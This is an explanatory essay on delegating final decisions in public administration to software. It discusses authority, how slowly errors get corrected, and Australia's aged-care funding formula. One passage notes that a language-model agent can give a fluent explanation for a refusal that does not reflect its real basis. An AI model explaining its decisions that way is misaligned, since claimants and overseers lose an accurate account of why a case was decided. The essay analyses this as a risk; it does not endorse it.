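# Delegating final decisions in public administration and firms to automated systems

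## What it means to give a machine the final say

Public agencies and large firms decide large numbers of individual cases, such as benefit claims, visa applications, refunds and job applications. Software has helped with the paperwork for decades, and in some cases it now also makes the decision, without an official or manager looking at the file. People disagree about whether this makes large institutions quicker to put things right or just harder to argue with, partly because they lump together arrangements that work quite differently.

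A benefit claim shows the differences. Suppose a woman who works part-time claims a monthly payment for people on low incomes. Her employer runs the payroll early before a holiday, so it reports two months' wages to the tax office in one month. On that month's figures, she earns too much to qualify.

Under decision support, software fetches the wage record, compares it with the income limit and recommends a refusal. An official opens the file, notices that it shows two paydays and grants the claim. The official has final authority, which is the power to settle a case so that the result takes effect without anyone else's agreement.

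Suppose the software itself refuses a woman's claim. She receives a refusal letter and no money. This is an automated decision, meaning one that takes effect without meaningful human judgement on the individual case, though legal definitions differ in detail. An official may still override it by replacing the software's result with a different one, but someone must first bring the case to the official's attention, and until then the woman goes unpaid.

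In the most complete form of delegation, staff cannot override the system. They can see that the two paydays caused the refusal and agree with the applicant that it is absurd, but they cannot change it. The applicant can only appeal, which here means asking a court or tribunal outside the agency to examine the decision afresh.

Existing programmes fall at different points along this range. Raso and Adelmant's *Bureaucracy* describes Britain's Universal Credit, where software calculates monthly payments from wage data supplied by employers, though claimants also have a caseworker. In Norway, software finds eligible families in government databases and pays them child benefit without an application or a caseworker. In Canada, an algorithm automatically approves "low-risk" tourist visa applications from Chinese and Indian citizens and passes the others to an official.

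The woman's claim also shows the difference between three powers that people often confuse. Someone decides the claim, someone may be able to change that decision afterwards, and someone can change the rule behind it, which counts all wages reported in a month as that month's income. An official who can override the decision can get the woman her money, but if the rule stays the same, the next claimant with an early payday will also be refused. A software team can rewrite the rule without helping her if the new version applies only from next month. When an agency promises that humans remain in control, it may mean any one of these powers.

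### Authority on paper and in practice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Even software meant only to support decisions can have real authority while a person keeps the formal authority.

In their model a superior and a subordinate have to choose one project from several. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The subordinate succeeds with probability e and the superior with probability E. A superior who has found out picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. A superior who has not found out approves the proposal, and sensibly so, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. Her expected payoff is

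E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of her own effort. The middle term is the rubber stamp. It applies in a share (1 − E)·e of cases, and in those the subordinate has real authority while the superior keeps every formal right to overrule.

In a benefits office where software recommends decisions, the official is the superior and the software is the subordinate. The software returns a recommendation on every file, so e is 1. If the official has time to examine only one file in ten, E is 0.1, and the software controls the other nine outcomes. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are familiar in benefits offices. This can happen even when the official is diligent and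 sceptical. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having evidence that should lead one to question it, would further increase the software's control.

One half of Aghion and Tirole's theory applies poorly to software. Their main reason for giving authority away is that a subordinate whom nobody can overrule will work harder to find good projects, but giving software authority does not increase its effort. The model therefore explains how control gradually shifts to a machine better than it explains why an institution should want that.

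*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a case of overload at the US Department of Agriculture. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead there, said the department can no longer keep a person in the loop: "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was talking about AI tools in government IT, not software that decides farm payments, and he would give those tools minimal privileges on closely monitored networks. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop. Still, a department that cuts staff but keeps the same caseload lowers E, even if job descriptions don't change.

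A human signature on a decision is therefore weak evidence that a person made it. The US Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the federal civil service, accepts this. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, told agencies that the test is "functional, not formal", so an AI output can be the principal basis of a decision even where a human formally approves it. The software supplied the justification if an official rejects an applicant for recorded reasons that merely restate the software's, but not if the official has read the application and would reach the same result from the documents alone. Kupor wants the file to show which of these happened by recording the official's own conclusion and the material behind it. That is sensible, but an overloaded office could presumably learn to write such notes by rote as well.

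### From the front desk to the design team

The idea that an office should work like a machine is much older than computers. In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as a hierarchy of trained officials who apply general rules in the same way to every case. This promises fairness, since the outcome of a claim should not depend on which official handles it. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) points out that Weber meant this as an ideal type, a standard of comparison that no real office fully meets.

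Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, studied officials who deal directly with the public, such as police officers, teachers and social workers, and called them street-level bureaucrats. They have to fit abstract rules to particular people, so they use discretion, choosing among lawful results according to the case. Lipsky argued that their choices, added together, are the policy that the public actually gets. The official who noticed the two paydays was a street-level bureaucrat, and so is an official who sends a claimant away because it is nearly five o'clock.

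Bovens and Zouridis (2002) observed in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that by the turn of the century front-line officials had vanished from some large public agencies, and that system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. In what they called a system-level bureaucracy, somebody still chooses how to treat an early payday, but makes that choice once, for everyone, while writing the code, and perhaps without noticing that it is a choice.

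People may still influence decisions after a machine is given the final say. Raso and Adelmant argue that automation shifts officials' work elsewhere rather than replacing it. Claimants fill in the forms, employers send the wage data, and in many welfare programmes the software's calculation depends on how a caseworker has described the claimant's situation. Pääkkönen and colleagues reach a similar view by drawing on the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that under rigid rules, discretion goes to whoever handles what the rules leave uncertain. Judging an existing arrangement therefore requires looking at who enters the data as well as who signs the decision.

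### How the software reaches a result

How much a designer settles in advance depends on the kind of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five classes, but three broader groups are enough for discussing final authority.

With **hand-coded rules**, people write out the conditions for a decision, such as refusing an application if monthly income exceeds the limit. The same facts always give the same result, and a programmer can trace a refusal back to the rule that caused it. Public-benefits platforms in several US states work this way, including Florida's ACCESS and California's CalWIN, and they have typically failed because someone coded a policy wrongly. Thousands of rules can still interact in ways that nobody can keep track of. But the early-payday problem would probably need only a small correction,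 if somebody has the power to make it.

To build a statistical score, designers supply past cases with known outcomes, and a program works out how much weight to give each fact to best predict those outcomes. It then applies those weights to the facts of a new case and returns a score. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a formula fitted to old child-welfare records. A score doesn't decide a case until someone chooses the cut-off that triggers an action, and that cut-off is a rule like any other.

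Auditors can read the weights in a formula like Allegheny's, but reading the weights in a large neural network is not useful, so they have to test it by feeding it cases. Both kinds of system carry over habits from the past cases used to build them. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that had been trained on ten years of applications and had learned to mark down references to women's colleges. A fraud score might flag the woman with two paydays because earlier claimants with uneven wages turned out to owe money, and there would be no single faulty line to correct.

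A language model learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and developers then adapt it to many tasks. A language-model agent is such a model with tools attached. It can open the file, query the wage database, choose its next step from what it finds, write the letter and start the payment. An agent might well spot the two paydays that a fixed rule would miss. It might also give a fluent reason for a refusal that has little to do with the actual cause, since, as Rystrøm and colleagues warn, nothing guarantees that a model's explanation reflects the real basis of its output. They consider the use of agents in government to be at an early stage, and give the example of Bürokratt, an Estonian state chatbot whose developers are extending it to fetch information from public databases by itself.

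An agent's decisions also depend partly on rules set outside the institution, because the agency writes the instructions but the supplier trained the model. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) tested how this affects managers who take advice from commercial models. Park gave four models twenty business scenarios with two options each, then changed the circumstances to see whether the recommendations would change. Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, the stage at which a developer fits a model to its chosen values. The version with alignment training was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the new circumstances gave a legitimate reason to do so.

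Park calculates that lopsided defaults are hard to shift, since reversing a recommendation that a model gives 99% of the time takes about three times the deviation needed at 90%. The scenarios were staged and did not involve any firm's actual decisions. Even so, an organisation could have the power to make and override decisions and still depend on its supplier to change part of the rule. Park also applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off on the decisions.

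### How much of this exists now

The United States publishes the most convenient official figures. Federal agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence services must list their uses of AI every year for the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The consolidated list for 2025, published in April 2026, has 3,611 entries.

Sources disagree on how much reported federal AI use grew in 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% and 56 reporting agencies, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69% and 41. The first growth rate starts from a 2024 total of 1,757 use cases and the second from roughly 2,130. Some of the growth is also just fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman, in FedScoop's *Disclosed government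 AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, attributed to changed reporting requirements and not to any major change in use.

Agencies classed 445 of the uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. In an April 2025 memorandum, OMB defined high-impact AI as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, with or without human oversight. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of these uses. The label applies whether or not the software makes the final decision. The department's high-impact entries include a tool that summarises clinical data, a voice bot for call centres, and a network-security tool with "automated enforcement" in its name, which suggests that it may come closer to making final decisions.

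Most of the listed uses do not give the system final authority. Nearly 88% fall outside the high-impact class, and the most common categories are science and administrative functions. Many are also not yet in regular operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 1,818 of the 3,611 as deployed or piloted, and Brookings reports that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status are at the pilot stage or earlier.

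The list does not show how many of the systems hold final authority. The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has fields for a fail-safe and an appeal process, which agencies must complete for deployed high-impact uses, but no field for whether an official must agree before a result takes effect. Brookings also found some of the required risk information missing for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses.

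Agencies also decided that 110 uses in presumptively high-impact categories were not high-impact, often because the output was not the "principal basis" of a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that this definition is "extremely narrow". Scholars also dispute whether hand-coded rules count as AI, so a tally of AI may leave out some of the systems that have been used longest to settle benefit claims.

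## Would it make a large institution slower or less responsive?

People who disagree about whether automation speeds up an agency are often measuring different delays. The earlier example of the woman whose employer paid her twice in one month involves three. Decision time is how long she waits for a first answer to her claim. Correction time is how long she then waits for a right answer if the first was wrong. Rule-change time is how long the agency takes to stop counting two paychecks as one month's income.

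Software shortens decision time, and few critics deny it. They object that it can make an institution less responsive, which depends on how long the institution takes to correct decisions and change rules. An agency could become much less responsive even while deciding much faster, and its average figures might still look very good.

### How an average can mislead

The numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no real agency.

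| | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Days to a first decision | 30 | 1 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 8% | 5% |
| Further days to correct an error | 60 | 300 |
| Average days to a right decision | 34.8 | 16 |
| Days to a right decision after an error | 90 | 301 |

The average wait is d + e·c, where d is the decision time, e the error rate and c the correction time. This gives 30 + 0.08 × 60 = 34.8 days for staff and 1 + 0.05 × 300 = 16 days for software. The software makes fewer mistakes and more than halves the average wait, but a person who gets a wrong decision waits 301 days instead of 90. Out of every thousand claimants, 950 get a correct decision from the software in a day, and the other 50 account for about 94% of the total waiting time. With staff, the 80 people who get wrong decisions account for about a fifth of the total.

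The software is faster on average mainly because it saves 29 days on first decisions. The error rate matters less, since software that got 11% of claims wrong would still be slightly faster on average. Correction time could rise to 676 days before the staff became faster on average, but people who receive a wrong decision are worse off with the software once correction takes more than 89 days. Between those two figures, a manager who watches only the average will see an improvement even though these people are worse off.

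The example also assumes that every error is eventually corrected. People who give up never receive a correct decision, and an agency that averages only completed cases will leave them out of its average. The example counts a day spent waiting for a first answer the same as a day spent under a wrong refusal, although the refused person may have lost money they were living on. It also treats errors as unrelated, when one bad rule can keep producing them.

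Corrections don't have to take 300 days when software makes the first decisions. If the agency moved some of the staff it no longer needed for those decisions to corrections, and got the correction time back down to 60 days, the average wait would fall to 4 days and a person with a wrong decision would wait 61. Both waits would be shorter than in the all-human office. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether corrections take longer once software decides, and why they would.

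### Why correction might take longer

Deciding a claim requires only the facts that the designers planned for, but correcting a decision requires someone who can hear an unexpected fact, see that it matters and act on it. In an office run by people, an official who opens a file to decide it may also notice the early payday. When nobody opens the files, the institution has to pay someone separately to notice such things. It can therefore carry out decisions quickly but be slow to respond to what people tell it, even without ill will or bad engineering.

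*Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) argues that a teacher or police officer who meets an unusual case can rethink what the rule is for before deciding, whereas a trained algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with great confidence. That boundary changes only afterwards, if someone reports the mistake and retrains the system. The paper's example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photos, Facebook allowed them, and its moderators then had to debate whether a photo still counted as breastfeeding if the baby wasn't feeding or the child was much older. Algorithms now look for nudity and settle some of these questions by removing the photo.

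This theory rests on an analogy and a few case studies. It describes what officials can do but doesn't measure how often they do it, and an official with two hundred files waiting may not rethink anything.

The freezing is more literal with hand-coded rules. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a Colorado benefits system that applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public comment process for regulations. The system ended breast cancer patients' cover under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. It also required caseworkers to ask applicants whether they were beggars. Correcting one patient's file would have left the unlawful limit in place for the next patient, so the time taken to change the rule mattered more here than the time taken to correct a single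 case.

Corrections can also fail because no one has the job of making them. *The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018) studied how the Dutch civil registry's data system excluded people. *Dismantling Digital Cages* (Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe, 2022) explains a digital cage as a set of algorithms and linked databases so rigid that automation creates its own reality. It retells the case of a woman whose car was listed incorrectly in an official register. The error spread, leaving her with large, mistaken tax debts at several public bodies. Nobody told her about the registration, and she couldn't find out who had made the mistake or which body could correct it.

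Each of those bodies may have properly processed the data it received. An official at any one of them could have believed her and still lacked the power to change the record at its source, so the other bodies would have kept relying on it. Widlak, in a talk for the Dutch computing association NLUUG, said that this kind of architecture has left government unable to see the problems it causes or correct errors. That is a sweeping conclusion, and the car case shows how a cage works but not how many people are caught in one.

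Unusual cases may be more common than they sound, though. In *Experiencing Social Exclusion and Distrust*, Palukka, Koski and colleagues (2025) recorded group discussions with people in mental health rehabilitation about their digital dealings with the state, and report that most participants saw themselves as irregular and exceptional cases. The participants don't represent claimants in general, but benefits systems exist to serve people like them. If one claimant in two hundred has an early payday, another has a misregistered car and a third has an illness that comes and goes, the exceptions can add up to a sizeable part of the caseload.

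### Losing the people who could change the rule

Calo and Citron think automation undermines the reason for having agencies. Legislatures hand power to agencies because the world is complicated, and agencies are supposed to build up expertise and adapt quickly as things change. An agency gives up both its expertise and its ability to adapt when it buys a system it doesn't understand.

Their main example is Arkansas, which in 2016 began using an algorithm instead of nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Other people with severe disabilities went for hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine. Officials admitted in federal court that they did not know how the system worked. They and their partners also admitted that they had missed errors the residents' lawyers found, and often lacked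 the expertise to find them.

This makes rules slower to change, because people who can't tell that a rule is wrong won't try to change it. It took an expensive lawsuit and a court injunction to reveal the error about feet, which the agency's own staff would once have caught. However, Calo and Citron draw on cases that ended in litigation, so their evidence shows how badly automation can go more than how it usually goes. They want agencies to keep using technology but to choose tools that add to the agencies' own expertise.

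Design habits can make an institution less responsive. Nouws and colleagues observed ten meetings of a group of Dutch public bodies in 2020 and interviewed four project leaders. In principle, the department that would use a system set its goals, but it relied so heavily on technical staff to say what was possible that they ended up leading the design. An outside company usually built the software. The participants also tended to treat design as a process that ends, rather than one to revisit. A project that ends at launch has no obvious way to deal with a claimant who turns up six months later. Four interviews are limited evidence for a general claim, however.

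Some people may also come to benefit from the rule as it is. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trust it without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with poorer grain until the blend just qualified for the better price. Farmers felt robbed, but found it hard to organise against a scheme that looked technical.

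Software that settles claims sorts people into grades in much the same way. A supplier may earn its fees from the existing design, and a finance ministry may have already budgeted for the savings from a strict rule. Neither has to defend the rule in public, because it stays in force as long as changes are delayed. This also happens with paper rules, but automation probably strengthens the effect where the interested party is the only one who can read the code.

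*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to whole societies. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests, they argue, only because they needed human participation. If machines replace that participation, these institutions lose much of their incentive to look after people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. This can happen without any machine seeking power, and aligning each system with its designer's intentions would not prevent it.

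*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. They are also harder to apply to a single agency such as a benefits office, which never depended on its claimants for revenue and so has no such dependence to lose. It did depend on its staff, who could complain, delay work or quietly find a way to pay someone. If the Kulveit mechanism works inside a single agency, it probably works through the staff, because managers who no longer need them no longer need to hear what they have noticed.

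### Human hierarchies are rigid too

So far, this section has compared software with an office where officials notice problems and can act on them. Many offices aren't like that, some because they have too few staff. If a thousand claims arrive each week and the staff can decide 950, the queue grows by 50 a week, or 2,600 a year, however conscientious they are. If the same staff handle corrections, those wait too. Automating the routine claims could then speed up corrections by giving officials time to listen.

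Other offices have enough staff but are still inflexible. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) describes how a sensible law becomes rigid as it passes down a hierarchy. A US information-security law offers government software teams about three hundred controls, and teams are meant to choose the ones that suit their project. In practice they routinely have to implement all of them, which can add months or years and takes time away from testing whether the software is secure.

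Several layers of managers must sign before a launch, and most of them can't judge which controls matter. If something goes wrong, an official who approved a shorter list of controls will have to explain that decision, but nobody has to explain insisting on the full list. Shortening the list requires everybody's agreement, so a single objection is enough to restore it. Each layer also makes the rule a little stricter than the layer above intended, which Pahlka calls a "cascade of rigidity".

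Her best example is the hiring of Jack Cable, a young man who in 2017 beat 600 other researchers in a Defense Department contest to find security flaws in its software. The team that ran the contest encouraged him to apply for a job, but a human resources officer could not connect the programming languages on his résumé with the wording of the job description and rejected him in the first round. When the team intervened, he was advised to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply. The department hired him only after increasingly senior officials stepped in.

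The person who made that decision had the file and a phone, but the process had trained them not to use their judgement. A language model would surely have recognised the skills. This case makes Alkhatib and Bernstein's contrast between officials who reflect and algorithms that can't look rather idealised.

Pahlka warns that procedural safeguards on automation, like those in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, are likely to work as barricades. The order, since revoked, called for public consultation, studies of fairness, a way to appeal and a right to opt out. Making a US regulation through public notice and comment takes four years on average, and software can go out of date in months. She also asks how anyone would opt out of having a machine read the address on an envelope, which the Postal Service has relied on since the 1960s.

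They can also delay repairs. If each change to a benefits system needs the same review as the original launch, a procedure meant to protect claimants keeps the bad rule in force until the correction for early paydays is approved.

Pahlka's evidence is mostly an insider's anecdotes. They are good enough to establish that removing software would not by itself bring back discretion, but they don't make a case for removing officials. She wants civil servants to have more room for judgement, and agencies to have more people who understand their operations. When she worked on California's unemployment backlog in 2020, none of the department's 5,000 staff understood how its computer systems fitted together, and it had spent eleven years trying to buy a replacement. Giving such a department an automated system with the final say would add another system its staff didn't understand.

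### What language models change

Much of the case against automated decisions dates from before language models could do office work. Unlike coded rules, a language model can read the letter in which the woman explains her employer's holiday payroll, connect it with the two paydays, and ask the employer to confirm the dates. The order of events that Alkhatib and Bernstein describe now applies less strictly, because such a model can consider how a rule's purpose applies to an unfamiliar case before it decides.

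It may also be quicker to change. Farrell and Shalizi note that developers rarely update the largest models because training them is so expensive, but operators can quickly rewrite the hidden instructions given to a model. An agency could add a sentence about early paydays to those instructions and apply it to every new claim the next morning. It could also search old files for everyone affected by the previous rule and pay them without waiting for complaints. Retraining thousands of officials would take far longer. This is probably the best argument that automation could make an institution more responsive.

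Farrell and Shalizi point out that statistical models gain accuracy in common situations at the expense of rare ones, and may not indicate when a case is rare. A model that decides one strange case well doesn't necessarily apply the lesson to the next, as a moderator or a judge would, unless someone builds a way to record it. Even if a model reads a file well, that doesn't help the claimant if the agency forbids it to depart from the coded result, as a cautious agency might well do. Pahlka's cascade would apply to the model's instructions too.

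Advocates of an "agentic state", in which software agents do much of the administrative work, expect far more. Farrell and Shalizi discuss a proposal by Bullock and colleagues for a single vast system, at least as capable as humans in every field, that would route information and complete tasks faster than humans can. It would not be limited by human attention, and it would treat similar cases alike. Bullock and colleagues accept that such a state might also become harder to understand and leave less room for individual freedom.

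Farrell and Shalizi object that this misunderstands what bureaucracies do. Officials carry out programmes, but they also settle conflicts between aims that have no common measure, as when American planners during the Second World War had to balance military production against civilian needs. Much of the coordination happens sideways and upwards, as offices continually adjust to one another, and an instruction to optimise doesn't specify which aim should give way. The objection is strong against a plan to automate a whole government but weaker against automating child benefit, where the legislature has already made most of the trade-offs and usually only the facts are in question.

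In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of the transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, better models alone won't determine whether a large institution becomes slower or less responsive. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and expect technology to adapt to them. They see institutions as a source of stability in a turbulent period, but think institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

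They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They want people to respond to this by looking for ways to improve trials. The same reasoning applies to a benefits office. A new model can shorten decision times on the day it goes live, but the time it takes to correct a decision depends on who reads complaints, whether that person is allowed to change a result, and how many complaints there are. A better model doesn't by itself improve any of these.

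### The claim that AI destroys institutions

Some critics think reform of this kind cannot work. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field, such as medicine, as distinct from the organisations that embody them, such as hospitals. They argue that institutions survive by adapting within a framework of roles and rules, and that the ordinary use of AI erodes their ability to do so.

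Hartzog and Silbey predict that institutions that rely on automated systems will become rigid and lose their legitimacy, for three reasons. First, people who hand over skilled work lose the skill, and the institution loses its way of passing knowledge from one employee to the next. Second, automatic enforcement hides the rules and removes opportunities to question them. Third, people who deal with machines all day lose the solidarity and the practice in disagreement that working together requires.

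The second reason bears most directly on final authority. The example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error. Software can be built to raise an alarm or decline a task, but it has no career to risk and no standing in the hierarchy, so superiors can ignore its objection with little consequence. An agency that replaces its last human decision-makers therefore loses objections that are harder to ignore, even if the software is usually more accurate.

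But damage to institutions is far from their destruction. In the abstract of his reply, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* (2026), Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, asks what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with. The institutions they describe deliberate openly and share a purpose, which real ones often don't. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, for example, doesn't have the option of choosing a good lawyer over an AI. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", but they treat this as background when they ought to compare AI with institutions in that condition.

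Their evidence is also weaker than their conclusion. One study they cite as evidence that skills are lost relies on workers' own reports of how hard they were thinking. Another found that about half of the people who received shoddy AI-made work from a colleague thought the colleague less capable and less reliable, but that seems a reasonable reaction to shoddy work whether or not AI made it. Neither study follows an institution over time to see whether it becomes slower to change.

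Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the article for the law journal Jotwell (2026), is more sympathetic and finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point. He values the article's attention to roles and commitments, which a tally of outputs would leave out. He also reads Hartzog and Silbey as making a precautionary argument, that a catastrophic and irreversible harm justifies action before there is proof of it. Still, he notes that the decline they describe was well under way before AI, which he compares to an accelerant poured on a burning house.

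That comparison seems about right for final authority. If an agency already ignores its front-line staff, software will let it ignore more people faster. Hartzog and Silbey identify real ways this could happen but don't show that it must. The precautionary reading works better for some decisions than others, since an agency can reverse a wrongly refused refund much more easily than it can rebuild a profession.

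### A state that obeys too quickly

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, worries instead that automation could make government too efficient for a liberal democracy (*The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, The Regulatory Review, 2025). Unlike software, which carries out its orders, officials argue with each other, demand reasons and go slow on orders they oppose. He counts this friction as a protection against hasty or tyrannical uses of power.

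He reserves the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms support institutions that remain genuinely human. In what he calls an "algoarchy", those institutions no longer offer any resistance, and a few people at the top exercise authority without interruption. Having a human in the loop doesn't prevent this, because isolated workers who click "approve" have formal authority but no power to resist, much like the overloaded official who signs nine files in ten without reading them.

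Farrell and Shalizi quote a similar prediction by Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan. Today a chief executive's command loses some fidelity at each layer of management. In future, Ball wrote, the boss will say "jump" and up to millions of agents will ask "how high?" He found it interesting that the technology was arriving just as Republicans were advancing the theory that a president holds executive power absolutely.

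Leaders may not get quite that much obedience. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if leaders rely on reports written by language models, subordinates will start shaping the documents the models read. They point to China, where the central government judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials learned to massage the figures. But Livermore's concern applies even if control is imperfect, as long as the people who would have objected are no longer there.

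Livermore's examples show that much depends on the kind of decision. Albania has announced that an AI avatar will choose all of its government suppliers, for contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year. He thinks this may be defensible, given the country's problem with corruption. But he adds that a contract can also help bring a new community into political life, and that software built to prevent favouritism might not distinguish this from favouritism. With disability benefits, he fears that caseworkers would lose the power to respond to what a claimant has lived through.

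Pahlka and Livermore are concerned with delays that fall on different people, though they seem to contradict each other because the layers of approval she wants to thin out are made up of people who can say no. A compliance officer who insists on three hundred controls makes the public wait longer for software that works, and that wait protects nobody from tyranny. But if a caseworker refuses to enforce a plainly absurd rule that would cut off a family, the delay falls on the government and the family keeps its income.

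An agency could therefore speed up payments and still keep officials who can delay a cut. Livermore would probably want more than that, because he cares about a workplace in which officials talk to each other and push back together. Assigning a few people to review the software's harshest decisions may not create that. His objection would also apply even if every error were corrected immediately. If a government sets out to do something unjust and its software does it without error, every decision follows the rule and there is nothing for an appeal to correct.

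## A test in public administration: aged care funding in Australia

Since 1 November 2025, a formula has set how much funding an older Australian gets from Support at Home, the national programme that subsidises care in people's homes. A trained assessor interviews the person and a second official formally makes the decision, but neither may change the level of ongoing funding the formula sets. The government removed that power before the programme began. The case shows what happens when staff think a result is wrong but have no authority to change it.

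### From an interview to a funding level

The assessor records the interview in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a long digital questionnaire. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), assessors can enter the answers online, in an app that works offline, or on paper first. Non-clinical assessors do home support assessments, and clinical assessors do the more comprehensive ones. The IAT contains eleven clinically validated tests, and the assessor uses those that apply.

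An algorithm then turns the answers into a classification. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers. The first measures what the person can do, and the second measures how well their needs are already being met. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complicated than that of someone with similar abilities and help. Suppose a man is losing his memory and can't shower alone, but his daughter helps him shower every morning. The first layer would record that he can't shower alone, the second would record his daughter's help, and the third might record his memory loss.

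The result is one of eight levels of ongoing Support at Home funding, a place in a separate programme for people who need less help, or a finding that the person is eligible for neither. Another algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long someone waits for Support at Home funding.

Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department insists the tool is not artificial intelligence, since the algorithm follows rules and does not learn. That is mostly fair, but an official wrote in October 2025 that the third layer consists of regression equations, which are formulas with weights fitted to data. The tool therefore combines hand-coded rules with a statistical score. The same answers always produce the same level, and anyone with the equations could calculate it by hand.

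Under the Aged Care Act, an official called an assessment delegate approves access to services (section 65) and decides the classification (section 78). Section 78 decisions must follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules, which the department interprets as allowing only the ongoing level that the tool produces. The delegate has formal authority but no discretion, and must approve the result even after reading everything and disagreeing with it.

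The delegate checks the assessor's answers against the assessor's notes, so people still control what goes into the formula. As in Crozier's rigid offices, the lack of an open override probably moves discretion elsewhere, in this case to the interview. An assessor who thinks a woman needs level 4 and knows the tool will give her level 3 has a reason to describe her as a little frailer than she is. An open override would at least record that judgement.

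### How the override disappeared

In 2021 a royal commission recommended replacing Australia's separate aged care assessment programmes with a single process. The department developed the IAT in response and began a three-month trial in April 2023. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data. Taylor Fry understood that further testing would help determine how far a human decision-maker kept final responsibility for funding.

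The government decided fairly soon afterwards to remove the override. Officials told a Senate hearing that it made the decision in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That budget came out in May 2024, about eighteen months before launch.

The instructions to assessors came much later. The department's papers include a message, drafted in mid-October 2025 for release on 31 October, about a new edition of the assessment manual. It limited overrides to a few situations, such as recommending end-of-life care, short-term restorative care or a move into residential care. Assessors were not to use an override to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing support.

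Assessors could still override the software in permitted cases, but they had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides from launch. If an override broke the new guidance, it planned to raise the matter with the assessor's employer as part of managing the employer's contract. These five-year contracts are worth $1.5 billion in total, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. The department said it would take a "supportive and educational approach", but employers would have had a strong commercial reason to discourage overrides.

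Officials expected the objection that the department was removing assessors' ability to exercise clinical judgement. Their prepared answer was that assessors exercise that judgement while completing the tool. David Pocock, an independent senator, later asked officials what the assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm and it took no account of their qualitative input.

### The case for one rule

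Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, defended the arrangement in a June 2026 interview, which the department published as *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). He said that people had waited as long as ten months for an assessment under the old system, and that it had left unspent about $4 billion that could have gone to people who needed care. A person still carries out every assessment, and only the application of the rules is automatic. In Rae's view, the rules have to be the same for everyone, whichever organisation does the assessing.

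Limited funding makes this argument stronger. If the budget is fixed, raising one person's level leaves less for others, who aren't part of the conversation and can't object. An organisation whose assessors were generous with overrides would draw money towards its own clients, and families who argued well might do better than others. Restoring an unrestricted override could bring back the variation that the single system was meant to remove.

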